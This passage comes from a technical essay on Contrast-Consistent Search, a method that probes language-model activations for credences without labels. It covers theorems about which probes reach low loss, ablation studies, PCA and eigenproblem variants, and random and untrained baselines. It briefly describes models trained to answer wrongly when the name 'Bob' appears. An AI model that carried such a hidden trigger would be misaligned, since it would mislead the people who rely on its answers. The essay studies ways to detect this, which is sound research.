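Burns and colleagues tested CCS well inside this limit. They trained it on small numbers of pairs, using one prompt per dataset, and found that it often did well on held-out questions. Sometimes a single pair was enough, although results varied a lot between datasets. They took this as a sign that the direction is easy to find. With so few pairs, the loss permits almost any labelling, so it can hardly have selected the right one. The accuracy must come mostly from how the model arranges its activations and which solutions training reaches first, and little of it from the consistency objective. This gives some support to the hope that models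 represent truth prominently.

### More pairs and smaller weights

Above 2,049 pairs, the probe can no longer assign arbitrary scores to the activations. It may still fit many arbitrary labellings, because these require only scores with the right signs, not exact values. With 4,097 pairs or more, the sums x⁺ + x⁻ can span all 4,096 dimensions. If they do, exact consistency, which requires θ·(x⁺ + x⁻) = 0 for every pair, forces all the weights to be zero, and the probe outputs 0.5 for everything.

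A probe that stays confident and nearly consistent on many thousands of varied pairs has therefore found a direction along which the activations of paired texts lie opposite each other. Such a direction is unlikely to exist by chance. This is evidence against construction by memorising the training pairs, but misidentification remains possible, since the direction could represent the mood of the answer or someone's opinion. Held-out pairs can provide similar evidence with less data.

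In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues used about nine prompts per dataset, so 600 training questions gave roughly 5,400 pairs. They subtracted the means separately for each prompt. With 4,096-dimensional activations, this is too many pairs for the argument above to guarantee that a probe can fit any labelling. But nine versions of one question vary much less than nine different questions, so these pairs restrict the probe less than 5,400 pairs from different questions would.

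Regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, also affects which labellings minimise the total loss. An output of 0.99 needs a score of about 4.6. A weight vector of length 0.46 can produce that score if the activations typically lie 10 units from the centre along some direction, but the length must be 46 if they lie only 0.1 units away. The penalty is much larger for the longer vector, so labellings that depend on small differences between activations no longer reach the lowest total loss. Regularisation therefore favours features that spread the activations widely, which may or may not include truth.

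Farquhar and colleagues used no weight penalty, but they stopped training after 1,000 passes through the data, which also limits how large the weights can grow.

Training does not always find the same feature, even with the same data and model. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that 70 of 100 CCS runs reached at least 90% accuracy on a set of generic questions. Schouten and Bloem trained probes from 30 random starting points on each of their datasets. On Amazon reviews, all 30 scored 94% when they read the activation of the answer token. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%. On some datasets, one feature is so prominent that training nearly always finds it, but on others the result depends on the starting weights.

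### A similar result for disentangled representations

Farquhar and colleagues compare their findings with an earlier result about disentanglement, which means learning the separate factors behind a set of observations. In pictures of simple objects, these factors might be shape, size and position. A disentangled representation has a separate coordinate for each factor, so moving an object changes only the coordinate for position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled observations alone.

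The idea is easiest to see with two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, that both follow the standard bell curve. Define two new factors:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u and v are also independent and also follow the standard bell curve, but each depends on both z₁ and z₂. Any collection of pictures that z₁ and z₂ could have produced could equally have come from u and v, so a method given only the pictures cannot determine which pair is the real one. Locatello and colleagues extend this to other distributions by converting each factor to a bell curve, rotating, and converting back.

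In both cases, a transformation changes what the solution means without changing anything the method can observe or score. The transformation is a rotation for disentanglement and a reversal of the answers to chosen questions for CCS. The disentanglement theorem is stronger in one respect, because it applies to every unsupervised method, whatever its loss. Farquhar and colleagues' theorems apply to one loss and an unrestricted probe. They do not rule out that linearity, together with the structure of a trained model's activations, would favour the truthful solution over others that score equally well.

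Locatello and colleagues stress that disentanglement is still possible in practice, but their theorem means that it requires inductive biases in both the model and the data. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets, and found that random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also could not pick out the good models without labels, and choosing between CCS runs without labels poses much the same problem.

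Later work on contrastive learning, a related kind of training, suggests what a positive theorem would require. Contrastive learning trains a network to place related inputs close together and unrelated ones far apart. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts proofs that a common contrastive loss can recover the true factors behind the data up to a rotation, under assumptions about how the data arise. The paper also proves that when one of these assumptions, a diversity condition, fails, a distorted version of the factors can have a lower loss than any faithful one. A comparable guarantee for CCS would need assumptions about how language models represent their own credences and what distinguishes those credences from other coherent features.

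### What remains of the argument for credences

The theorems do not address the first two premises of the argument for credences, that models have credences and that these are roughly coherent. A model may well have coherent credences, and a probe that identified which statements the model accepts would be among the probes with the lowest loss.

They do refute the third premise (that few other features are coherent in the same way) if "feature" means any way of labelling the questions. Burns and colleagues made a narrower claim, that few features *in a language model* satisfy the consistency constraints. That claim could still be true, but the loss provides no support for it.

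One response, which Burns and colleagues suggest as an improvement, is to add more laws of probability. Laws for "and" and "or" do not help if the questions are logically unrelated, because any labelling of the separate statements extends to their combinations: "A and B" gets the label 1 when both statements have it, and "A or B" when at least one does. Relations between the questions are more useful. The letter-"p" rule answers "yes" to both "Is Paris in Spain?" and "Is Paris in France?", so requiring that the same city not be in two countries would exclude it. But this requirement would not exclude the beliefs of a person who thinks that Paris is in Spain and not in France. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to face this difficulty, because a capable model can simulate what other people believe.

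Another response is that the rivals may be few enough for researchers to list them all and work out which one is the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this too, because a system that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and it could have room for a great many of them. Their argument is plausible, but it concerns what would be useful to a model, and only experiments on trained models can show how many of these beliefs a linear probe can read.

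## What the consistency term contributes when probes are trained

The theorems show which probes have a low loss, but not which of those probes training finds. Schouten and Bloem investigated this by training probes on Llama-2-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, with the full loss and with parts of it removed. The probes were almost as accurate without the consistency term, but lost more than half of their advantage over guessing when the confidence term was removed.

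### Removing one term at a time

Schouten and Bloem used activations from layer 16, at the token that gives the answer, and trained each kind of probe from 30 random starting points. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. "Cities" consists of statements that a city lies in a certain country.

| Dataset | Full CCS | Confidence term only | Consistency term only | Consistency term only, altered training |
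|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 | 59 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 | 74 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 | 67 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 | 64 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 | 58 |

Deleting the consistency term lowered accuracy by at most six points, while deleting the confidence term lowered it by 26 to 35. This is surprising, because the confidence term by itself doesn't require a statement and its negation to get different outputs. In the symmetric version that Schouten and Bloem used, outputs of 0.99 and 0.99 have the same confidence term as outputs of 0.99 and 0.01. Yet probes trained with only the confidence term were still 98% accurate on cities.

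The consistency term made training more reliable. On IMDb, the accuracy of full CCS hardly varied between starting points, but without the consistency term its standard deviation was 9 points. On the translations, the standard deviation without the term was 8 points.

The 60% to 70% accuracy of probes trained on the consistency term alone overstates what the term contributes, because untrained probes with random weights often score well above 50% once labels fix their sign. The experiment also covered only datasets on which full CCS works well. Truth is probably prominent in the activations for these datasets, so they are the easiest cases for the confidence term alone.

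### Why the consistency term fails alone

Burns and colleagues added the confidence term to stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. A linear probe without a constant can do this either with weights that are all zero or with weights that point in a direction along which the training activations do not vary. Such directions always exist when there are fewer activations than dimensions. Schouten and Bloem ruled out both cases by fixing the length of the weight vector at one and removing every direction without variation. This did not restore the lost accuracy (last column of the table), so the confidence term must do something else as well.

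The consistency term also rewards directions along which the activations vary little. This effect can be seen by comparing the scores that two probes with unit-length weight vectors pass to the sigmoid for the same contrast pair, when the activations vary little along one probe's direction and a lot along the other's.

| Scores for "Yes" and "No" | Outputs | Consistency term | Confidence term (symmetric) |
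|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.03 | 0.505 and 0.507 | 0.00016 | 0.243 |
| 2 and −1.5 | 0.881 and 0.182 | 0.0040 | 0.014 |

The first probe does not usefully separate the two texts, since it gives both slightly positive scores. Because those scores are close to zero, its outputs are close to 0.5 and so sum to nearly one. The second probe places the texts far apart on opposite sides of zero, but its consistency term is about 25 times as large. Training on the consistency term alone would therefore favour the first probe. With the confidence term added, the second probe has a much lower total loss, 0.018 against 0.243.

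Schouten and Bloem checked this explanation by comparing the learned directions with the principal components of the activations. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. On IMDb, probes trained with only the consistency term learned directions nearly perpendicular to the first few components. Full CCS produced directions more closely aligned with these components, and the confidence term alone produced directions whose cosine similarity with the first component averaged over 0.5. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and for two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7B it would typically differ from 0 by only about 0.01.

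The confidence term therefore mostly selects for features that vary a lot, so probes are accurate when the difference between true and false answers is one of the largest in the data, as it often is at the answer token. When another feature varies more, the probe can track that feature instead of truth.

### Consistency relative to variation

Schouten and Bloem conclude that a probe should look for relative contrast consistency, which means that the two scores in a pair should cancel out relative to their size. If the scores are a and b, one way to measure this is the ratio

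(a + b)² / (a² + b²)

The ratio is 0 when the scores are exactly opposite and 2 when they are identical. For the scores 0.02 and 0.03 it is 1.92, close to the worst possible value, and for 2 and −1.5 it is 0.04. The ratio therefore ranks the two pairs in the opposite order from the consistency term.

To apply the ratio to a whole dataset, one adds up the numerators and the denominators over all pairs. Schouten and Bloem also use a version with a difference in place of the ratio:

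(a + b)² − (a² + b²) = 2ab

This is 0.0012 for the first probe and −6 for the second, and lower is better. Doubling both scores quadruples 2ab but leaves the ratio unchanged, so the difference version still gives some advantage to directions with large variation.

Both versions can be solved exactly, without training a probe step by step. Finding the best direction is an eigenproblem, a standard matrix calculation that returns a full list of directions. Each direction comes with a number, its eigenvalue, which here measures how strongly the paired activations oppose each other along that direction. The calculation has no random starting point, so it gives the same answer every time.

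Both versions are solved exactly, so their results don't depend on a starting point. Their accuracy was nearly the same as that of CCS where CCS was reliable, and usually fell between its best and worst runs where CCS depended on its starting point. On SNLI, for example, the median CCS run was 86% accurate at the answer token, compared with 82% for the difference version and 73% for the ratio version.

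Schouten and Bloem also hoped to find separate directions for classifying statements and for changing the model's behaviour. For classification they minimised the variation of the sums a + b, and for intervention they maximised the variation of the differences a − b. The two calculations gave the same directions in opposite order because (a + b)² + (a − b)² = 2(a² + b²), so small sums are equivalent to large differences, relative to the size of the scores.

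### What the eigenvalues reveal about a dataset

If the texts in each pair differ in only one feature, one eigenvalue should stand out from the rest. One does on the Amazon reviews, but on SNLI the eigenvalues decline gradually, so many directions are contrast-consistent to a similar degree. Schouten and Bloem found gradual declines on exactly the datasets where the accuracy of CCS varied most between runs. The instability therefore seems to come from the data, which contain several features the probe could find.

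COPA, the dataset of likely causes and effects, has two eigenvalues that stand out. The first belongs to the sentiment direction from the previous section. Schouten and Bloem worked out what it tracked by reading the examples with the most extreme scores. For the prompt "The scientist conducted an experiment", one end of the scale had "She fabricated her data" and the other had "She validated her theory". Scores were close to zero when neither option was much better or worse, as when someone pushed the gas pedal and either the car accelerated or its door opened.

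The second direction picked the right answer more often than any CCS run, so the model did represent something related to the right answer, but the unsupervised objective ranked sentiment higher. Eigenvalues can help researchers notice that a dataset contains two coherent features, but researchers still need labels or careful reading to choose between them. A single large eigenvalue shows only that one feature dominates, and that feature may not be truth.

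Schouten and Bloem also tested the method on data that deliberately varied several features. They wrote four versions of each statement about a city, with the right or the wrong country and with or without a negation. The calculation found three perpendicular directions. One separated true statements from false ones, another separated statements by whether the country was right, and the third separated them by whether they contained a negation. Each of these features takes opposite values in some of the possible contrast pairs. If a dataset only pairs statements with their negations, truth and the presence of a negation both change in every pair, and the consistency term cannot distinguish them. Levinstein and Herrmann's negation detector relied on this ambiguity.

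### Methods that leave consistency out

If the consistency term does little, methods without it should work about as well as CCS. Burns and colleagues tested two such methods. One applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences x⁺ − x⁻ and classifies each pair by its position along the first component. The other searches for a direction along which the differences form two clusters. On average, both came within about one percentage point of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate that PCA is about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS, and say that their experiments largely agree.

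That percentage makes PCA look slightly better than it is, because guessing would get 50%. PCA recovers about 95% of CCS's advantage over guessing. The gap between the two methods also varies by model. PCA was 3.6 points better than CCS on RoBERTa and 3.3 points worse on UnifiedQA. On T0, which the averages leave out, CCS reached 77.6% and PCA only 65.3%, but the clustering method reached 79.0%. Like PCA, the clustering method has no probability law in its objective, so the gap between CCS and PCA on T0 is not good evidence for the consistency term.

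Farquhar and colleagues also checked how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer. If two methods are each 90% accurate and make independent errors, they agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. In every case they examined, the methods agreed more often than their accuracies would predict if errors were independent. They take this as a sign that the consistency condition contributes little, but the evidence is fairly weak, because some questions are harder than others and any two reasonable methods would tend to fail on the same ones. Their comparison across the layers of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, is more persuasive, because on ordinary prompts PCA and another clustering method, k-means, did as well as CCS or better overall.

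The best evidence that consistency matters comes from Schouten and Bloem, who repeated their comparison with the probe moved one token, to the full stop after the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the median of the 30 runs for CCS and the difference version of the eigenproblem.

| Dataset | Answer: CCS | Answer: PCA | Answer: eigenproblem | Full stop: CCS | Full stop: PCA | Full stop: eigenproblem |
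|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 56 | 93 |
| Translations | 99 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon | 94 | 94 | 94 | 93 | 53 | 93 |
| IMDb | 87 | 87 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 89 |

At the answer token, the three methods perform almost identically. At the full stop, PCA's accuracy falls to near chance on three datasets, while CCS and the eigenproblem stay above 90%. PCA still finds accurate directions on those datasets but ranks them below others. Its second component is 97% accurate on cities and 92% on Amazon, and its fourth is 94% accurate on comparisons.

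A formula that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published in a 2024 analysis of these methods explains how this can happen. Along any direction, the variance of the differences is

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

where a and b are again the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts. The covariance is negative when a high score for one text goes with a low score for the other. PCA maximises the whole expression, so it rewards variation and opposition together. EleutherAI therefore argues that PCA has an implicit requirement of negation consistency, even though nobody put one into it.

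But PCA can choose a direction along which a and b are not opposed at all, if they vary enough along it. Suppose that along one direction a and b each have variance 10 and their covariance is 8, so they mostly rise and fall together. Their differences have variance 10 + 10 − 16 = 4. Along another direction each has variance 1 and their covariance is −0.9, so they are almost perfectly opposed, but their differences have variance of only 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8. PCA chooses the first direction. The difference version of the eigenproblem keeps only the covariance part of the formula, so it chooses the second. Schouten and Bloem think this is probably why PCA fails at the full stop.

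### Different directions with similar answers

The trade-off between variation and opposition can also be adjusted directly. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, introduced the midpoint-displacement loss for this purpose:

λ × mean of (a + b)² − (1 − λ) × mean of (a − b)²

The sum a + b is twice the midpoint of the two scores, and a − b is the gap between them. The weight vector has length one, and λ lies between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 gives PCA on the differences. Setting it to ½ gives 2ab, the quantity that Schouten and Bloem's difference version minimises. Values close to 1 require the two scores to cancel and put little weight on how far apart they are.

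Fry and colleagues searched for the λ that best reproduced the directions found by CCS. They tried only values from 0.9 upwards, because early runs had always ended in that range. The best values lay between 0.90 and 0.99 on all 20 combinations of datasets and activations. At λ = 0.98, for example, the penalty on squared sums has 49 times the weight of the reward for squared differences. So although the consistency term adds little to accuracy at the answer token, it seems to strongly affect which direction CCS finds.

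The two findings are compatible because probes with very different directions can give similar answers. On IMDb with DeBERTa, CCS was 95.5% accurate and PCA 95.0%, but the cosine similarity between their directions was only about 0.06. Averaged over all models and datasets, the similarity was 0.78 between separate runs of CCS, 0.63 between CCS and the best-matching midpoint-displacement loss, and 0.17 between CCS and PCA. PCA was still slightly more accurate than CCS on average (73% against 71%). It was much better on DeBERTa (86% against 77%) and much worse on the decoder, the text-generating part, of UnifiedQA (75% against 83%).

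Fry and colleagues raised the average accuracy to 76% with a different λ, but they used labels to choose it, so the comparison is unfair to CCS. Based on the accuracy they got with other losses, they attribute the success of CCS to the contrast pairs and consider the exact form of the loss inessential.

They also object to reading the outputs as probabilities. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the outputs of a CCS probe on UnifiedQA's decoder clustered around 0.5, yet the probe was 97.8% accurate. On the encoder, the part that reads the input, the outputs were much closer to 0 or 1, but accuracy was 52.3%. If these outputs were the model's credences, the model would be almost undecided where the probe is nearly always right, and confident where the probe is barely better than chance.

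This happens because CCS's averaged output is above 0.5 whenever the "Yes" text has the higher output, however small the gap. Outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 give the same answer as 0.99 and 0.01, so the order of two outputs can be informative even when both are close to 0.5.

### How many probes work

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) tested how many directions could work equally well as probes. Roger trained a CCS probe, then a second constrained to be perpendicular to the first, then a third perpendicular to both, and continued for 20 rounds. The experiment used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, a model trained only to predict text, and included only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy.

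When Roger trained the probes on all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, it went from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second. Combinations of the probes' directions often worked too. Including or leaving out each of the 20 directions gives about a million combinations, so identifying the right one would take at least 20 yes-or-no facts about it. Burns had suggested that a few such facts might be enough to pick out a model's beliefs, because there would be few truth-like features, but Roger concludes that picking them out might be hard.

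In the comments, Burns praised the experiment and agreed that CCS does not find a unique direction, but disputed what the experiment implied. Burns thought it mattered more how many of the directions are functionally different. If true and false answers form two well-separated clusters in a space with many dimensions, many different boundaries will separate them, and all will give nearly the same answers. Another commenter, Alex Mennen, illustrated this with a simple model in which every coordinate of an activation holds the same number plus a little noise. The coordinate directions are all perpendicular to one another, but the number can be estimated closely from any one coordinate.

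Perpendicular directions therefore do not have to represent separate features. Roger also found that removing a single direction reduced both CCS and supervised probes to guessing, which Burns took as a sign that there is functionally only one truth-like feature. But a probe that is 92% accurate and one that is 91% accurate could still disagree on as many as 17% of the questions. One of the two would be wrong on each of those questions, and that is where we would expect a probe for a common opinion to differ from a probe for the model's credence. Counting how often the 20 probes agree on such questions would test Burns's explanation directly.

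Roger also measured the loss on new questions, which Burns and colleagues had not reported. It was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text. The probes often gave high outputs to both "Yes" and "No", or low outputs to both. Their answers were usually still correct because the right answer tended to get the higher output. The two outputs summed to one on the training pairs, but this did not generalize reliably to new pairs, even where accuracy did. Burns replied that the distinction between training and test data matters less for an unsupervised method, since one can always add the questions of interest to the training data. That defence is reasonable if the aim is to get correct answers, but much weaker if the aim is to show that the outputs are credences, because the loss rewards coherence on the training pairs.

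### Consistency without the consistency term

The method still imposes consistency after the consistency term is deleted. Every variant discussed above still subtracts the group means or erases the difference between the groups in some other way, and compares the two texts in a pair before giving an answer. The comparison alone makes the final probabilities of "yes" and "no" sum to one. Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.7 for "No", which sum to 1.6. The averaged output for "yes" is (0.9 + (1 − 0.7))/2 = 0.6, and for "no" it is (0.7 + (1 − 0.9))/2 = 0.4. The arithmetic guarantees that the averaged outputs sum to one for any probe, including one with random weights.

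Comparing the two texts' scores also removes the effect of many of the features that the consistency term was meant to exclude. If a feature raises both scores by the same amount, the increase cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The letter-"p" detector in the previous section is such a feature, so it cannot favour either answer in a contrast pair, whatever loss the probe was trained with. EleutherAI always subtracted the scores of paired texts when testing its probes, and reports that this was often necessary for good performance.

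EleutherAI varied each term of the PCA objective separately. It used models trained to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer truthfully when "Alice" did. It trained the probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested how well they ranked answers to harder questions in Bob's. Scores were averaged over all layers with a uniform prompt format, and 0.5 is chance. The best settings, which rewarded variance and gave no weight to negation consistency, scored 0.648. Ordinary PCA, which weights variance and negation consistency equally, scored 0.611. A supervised probe based on the difference between the average activations for true and false examples scored 0.63.

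EleutherAI concludes from the averages over all layers that the consistency term was harmful, but stresses that every effect was small. At the earliest layer where probes came close to their best score on familiar data, every setting that gave full weight to variance worked well, with or without the consistency term. The contrast pairs also differed from the texts used in the models' special training. The experiment therefore gives some support to the view that the objective adds little. It is weaker evidence on whether consistency itself is useful, because every setting used the pairs and the subtraction.

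These results fit better with the view that contrast pairs already supply most of the consistency than with the view that consistency is irrelevant. At the answer token, the two texts have just diverged, and the largest difference left after mean subtraction is often whether the answer fits the question. When it is, almost any method will find it. At the full stop, other differences can be larger, and methods that look for opposed scores did far better than PCA. Schouten and Bloem report the accuracy of their ablated probes only for the answer token. The same ablation at the full stop would be a harder test of the confidence term, because on three datasets the direction along which the differences vary most is close to useless there.

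The case for interpreting CCS outputs as credences is about equally strong whether the consistency comes from the contrast pairs or the loss. Researchers write the pairs, so any feature that changes with the answer will appear consistent, as sentiment did in COPA. The stronger argument that probes find credences is that truth is often prominent enough in the model's activations for PCA to find it. This prominence doesn't come from a probability law in the objective. But high variance doesn't show that a feature is a credence, and the model's credences could vary less than its other features.

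## Controls that contain no credence: random directions, mismatched pairs and untrained networks

CCS uses no labels, so a control can't shuffle them and has to remove something else that a probe would need to find a credence. The obvious candidates are the probe's training, the link between a statement and its negation, and the language model's training. Researchers can remove one of these, leave the rest of the procedure unchanged, and compare the resulting coherence and accuracy with the real probe's. The comparison has to use held-out pairs, because a linear probe can be coherent on a few hundred training pairs whatever they contain.

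### Random directions

The simplest control is an untrained probe. Roger tested CCS probes with their random starting weights, and on some of the easier datasets they averaged 75% accuracy. CCS still did better, but Roger concluded that future studies should compare it with random probes rather than with the 50% expected from guessing. Burns accepted this recommendation but pointed out that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the errors to a fifth, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

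The results of Fry and colleagues support both. They averaged the accuracy of ten random directions on each of five datasets. The table gives the averages over the five datasets, in per cent.

| Activations | Random directions | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 63.6 | 68.6 | 88.4 |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 62.9 | 83.1 | 91.4 |
| DeBERTa | 72.9 | 77.4 | 91.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 56.0 | 55.1 | 75.8 |
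| Average | 63.9 | 71.1 | 86.7 |

On average, CCS is 21 points more accurate than guessing, but random directions alone are 14 points more accurate than guessing. In 8 of the 20 combinations of dataset and activations, CCS was less accurate than the average random direction. On DeBERTa's activations for AG News, a dataset of news articles, CCS scored 50.0% and random directions averaged 65.5%, so training led the probe away from information that an arbitrary direction would have picked up. Training helped most on BoolQ with UnifiedQA's decoder activations, where CCS reached 97.8% and random directions averaged 63.0%.

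Random directions score above 50% because researchers use labels to choose the sign. A direction and its reverse are equally likely to be drawn, so without that choice the average would be exactly 50%. For a probe that guessed at random, the choice would add only the 2 points mentioned earlier on 400 test questions, or about 9 points on 20 questions. Any gain beyond that requires activations that differ between true and false answers.

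A short calculation shows how large that difference has to be. Let R be the variance of x⁺ − x⁻ that comes from whether the right answer is yes or no, divided by the rest of its variance. Assume the two answers are equally common, and the other variation follows a bell curve and is spread evenly over many dimensions.

1. Along a random direction, the gap between the two kinds of question is proportional to |Z|, where Z follows the standard bell curve.
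2. With the better sign, the probe is right with probability Φ(√R·|Z|), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t.
3. Averaging over Z gives an accuracy of ½ + arctan(√R)/π.

Random directions average 53% accuracy if truth accounts for 1% of the total variance, 60% if it accounts for 10%, and 75% if it accounts for 50%. Real activations are more complicated, but a high random baseline suggests that something correlated with the right answer is prominent in them. Burns read Roger's result this way too.

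A random direction may contain some credence, because it can pick up part of whatever the model represents. It shows what a probe picks up without training on the consistency objective. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about a related control, which compresses each activation to 64 random combinations of its numbers. The compressed version keeps real information, so the paper treats it as a comparison rather than a chance baseline.

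Later studies have also used Roger's random-probe baseline. Canavan and colleagues report a random probe beside CCS and PCA, with its sign chosen in the same favourable way. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, drew ten million random probes, which shows how unusual a trained probe's score is as well as whether it beats the average. They fixed each probe's sign on easy questions in contexts where the model answers truthfully, then tested it on hard questions in contexts where the model makes systematic errors. A random probe can score below chance on this test because its sign is not chosen on the test questions. They still found that random directions with reasonable scores were fairly common.

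### Mismatched pairs

A second control keeps the same model and training but breaks the logical link within each pair. For example, it matches "Are cats mammals? Yes" with "Is Paris in Spain? No" instead of "Are cats mammals? No". The activations still come from the model, and each pair still has one "Yes" text and one "No" text, but the two texts no longer contradict each other, so the model's credences in them need not sum to one. The result below is a calculation of what this control should show rather than an experimental finding.

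Suppose that along one direction every true text has a score of 2 and every false text a score of −2, and that the answer to half the questions is yes. The sigmoid turns these scores into 0.881 and 0.119. In a matched pair, one text is true and the other false, so the outputs sum to one. In half of the mismatched pairs, the texts are both true or both false, so the outputs sum to 1.762 or 0.238 and the consistency term is 0.762² = 0.58. The term is zero in the other half, so its average over all the mismatched pairs is 0.29.

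Along another direction, the scores might be only 0.02 and −0.02. The last column gives the ratio (a + b)²/(a² + b²) from the previous section, with the numerators and denominators each summed over all pairs.

| Scores | Pairs | Consistency term | Confidence term (symmetric) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | matched | 0 | 0.014 | 0 |
| ±2 | mismatched | 0.29 | 0.014 | 1 |
| ±0.02 | matched | 0 | 0.245 | 0 |
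| ±0.02 | mismatched | 0.00005 | 0.245 | 1 |

Mismatching the pairs barely changes the consistency term along the second direction, because two outputs near 0.5 sum to nearly one however they are paired. A researcher who compared only this term could conclude that mismatching makes no difference. The ratio changes by the same amount in both cases, so it is the better measure for this control.

The control becomes more useful when researchers train a new probe on the mismatched pairs. The new probe can do as well on its training pairs as the real probe does, because the earlier proof that a linear probe can fit up to 2,049 pairs of 4,096-dimensional activations holds whether or not the two texts in a pair are about the same question. On held-out mismatched pairs, coherence should disappear. A probe that reads a two-valued feature like the one above, with no constant, can then reach a symmetric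 loss of 1/6 at best, with outputs of ⅔ and ⅓. A held-out loss of about 0.17 is therefore no evidence that a probe has found contradictory statements.

If the new probe stayed coherent on held-out mismatched pairs, it would have to be detecting something that differs between all "Yes" texts and all "No" texts. Levinstein and Herrmann's negation detector would fail in this way, since it would look coherent whichever sentences were paired.

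Another useful test would measure the accuracy of the probe trained on mismatched pairs when it is given properly matched questions. It might still answer them well, because the confidence term does not depend on how texts are paired in the same way as the consistency term does, and the confidence term alone was enough to find accurate probes at the answer token. That accuracy would not come from coherence between a statement and its negation.

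Researchers would need to balance the yes and no answers before mismatching the pairs. If 80% of the correct answers are yes, 68% of mismatched pairs still contain one true and one false text, so the control keeps much of the original structure.

### Untrained networks

An untrained network has the same architecture as the real model but random weights. It has learned nothing about cats or Paris, so it cannot have credences about them. It can still preserve a lot of information about the words it receives.

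Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, showed how well a probe can perform with that information. They trained classifiers with a hidden layer of 1,000 units on the representations of recurrent networks, some trained on text and some left with random weights. With about 50,000 labelled sentences, accuracy at tagging parts of speech was only 3 percentage points lower for the untrained network than for the best trained one. On a harder task with 1,327 tags that describe each word's grammatical role, the gap was 8 points.

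With 1% of the labelled sentences, the untrained network did worse than giving each word its most frequent tag. The best trained network lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on the harder task. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifiers had memorised which combinations of neighbouring words went with which tags. They tested this by training classifiers to identify the neighbouring words, and those using the untrained network did better than those using any trained one.

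Recent work still finds above-chance scores in random networks, though they are lower than in trained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features in the individual numbers of an activation, without training a probe. Its average scores for three models were 0.76 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.60 to 0.68 after the weights were replaced with random ones. The paper attributes the remaining above-chance performance to similarities between the input words, which survive the random layers. In two of the models, none of 175 features reached a score of 0.75 with random weights, but in the third, Mistral 7B, 11 did.

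If CCS were as coherent and accurate on held-out pairs from an untrained network as on pairs from the real model, the result would have to come from the wording of the texts, the architecture and the probe. Reading the outputs as credences would then be indefensible. Good accuracy on the untrained network would by itself suggest that certain words in the dataset reveal the answer.

Failure on an untrained network is harder to interpret. CCS needs a feature that combines the content of the question with the final "Yes" or "No", and a random network probably computes few such features. CCS should therefore do badly there even if the feature it finds in the trained network is fairly simple. Training on text produces representations of sentiment, opinion and topic as well as any representation of truth, and comparing the two networks does not show which of these the probe uses.

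### Replacing "not" with a meaningless word

Sadiekh and colleagues instead created their control by altering the text. Their polarity-aware CCS trains ordinary CCS probes on harmful and safe statements, then checks whether the outputs for opposed statements are consistent with each other. One dataset contains 1,250 statements in pairs that differ by a negation. The control version replaces every "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", so "They are not inferior" becomes "They are ttt inferior". A third dataset mixes negations with pairs that contrast a harmful and a safe view in different words.

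Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No". Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the probe's outputs on the safe statement, and h⁺ and h⁻ for its outputs on the harmful one. The two metrics are:

- polar consistency: ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − h⁺) × sign(h⁻ − s⁻)
- contradiction index: s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

Polar consistency is close to zero when accepting one statement goes with rejecting the other, and negative when "Yes" and "No" favour different statements. The contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The first two rows below are examples from the paper, and the other two apply its formulas to further cases.

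| Case | s⁺ | s⁻ | h⁺ | h⁻ | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Contradictory | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Accepts both | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The undecided probe gets a polar consistency of zero, which is a perfect score, so Sadiekh and colleagues also use the contradiction index. The last row shows the scores expected on the control data if a model ignored "ttt" and so treated the two statements as the same.

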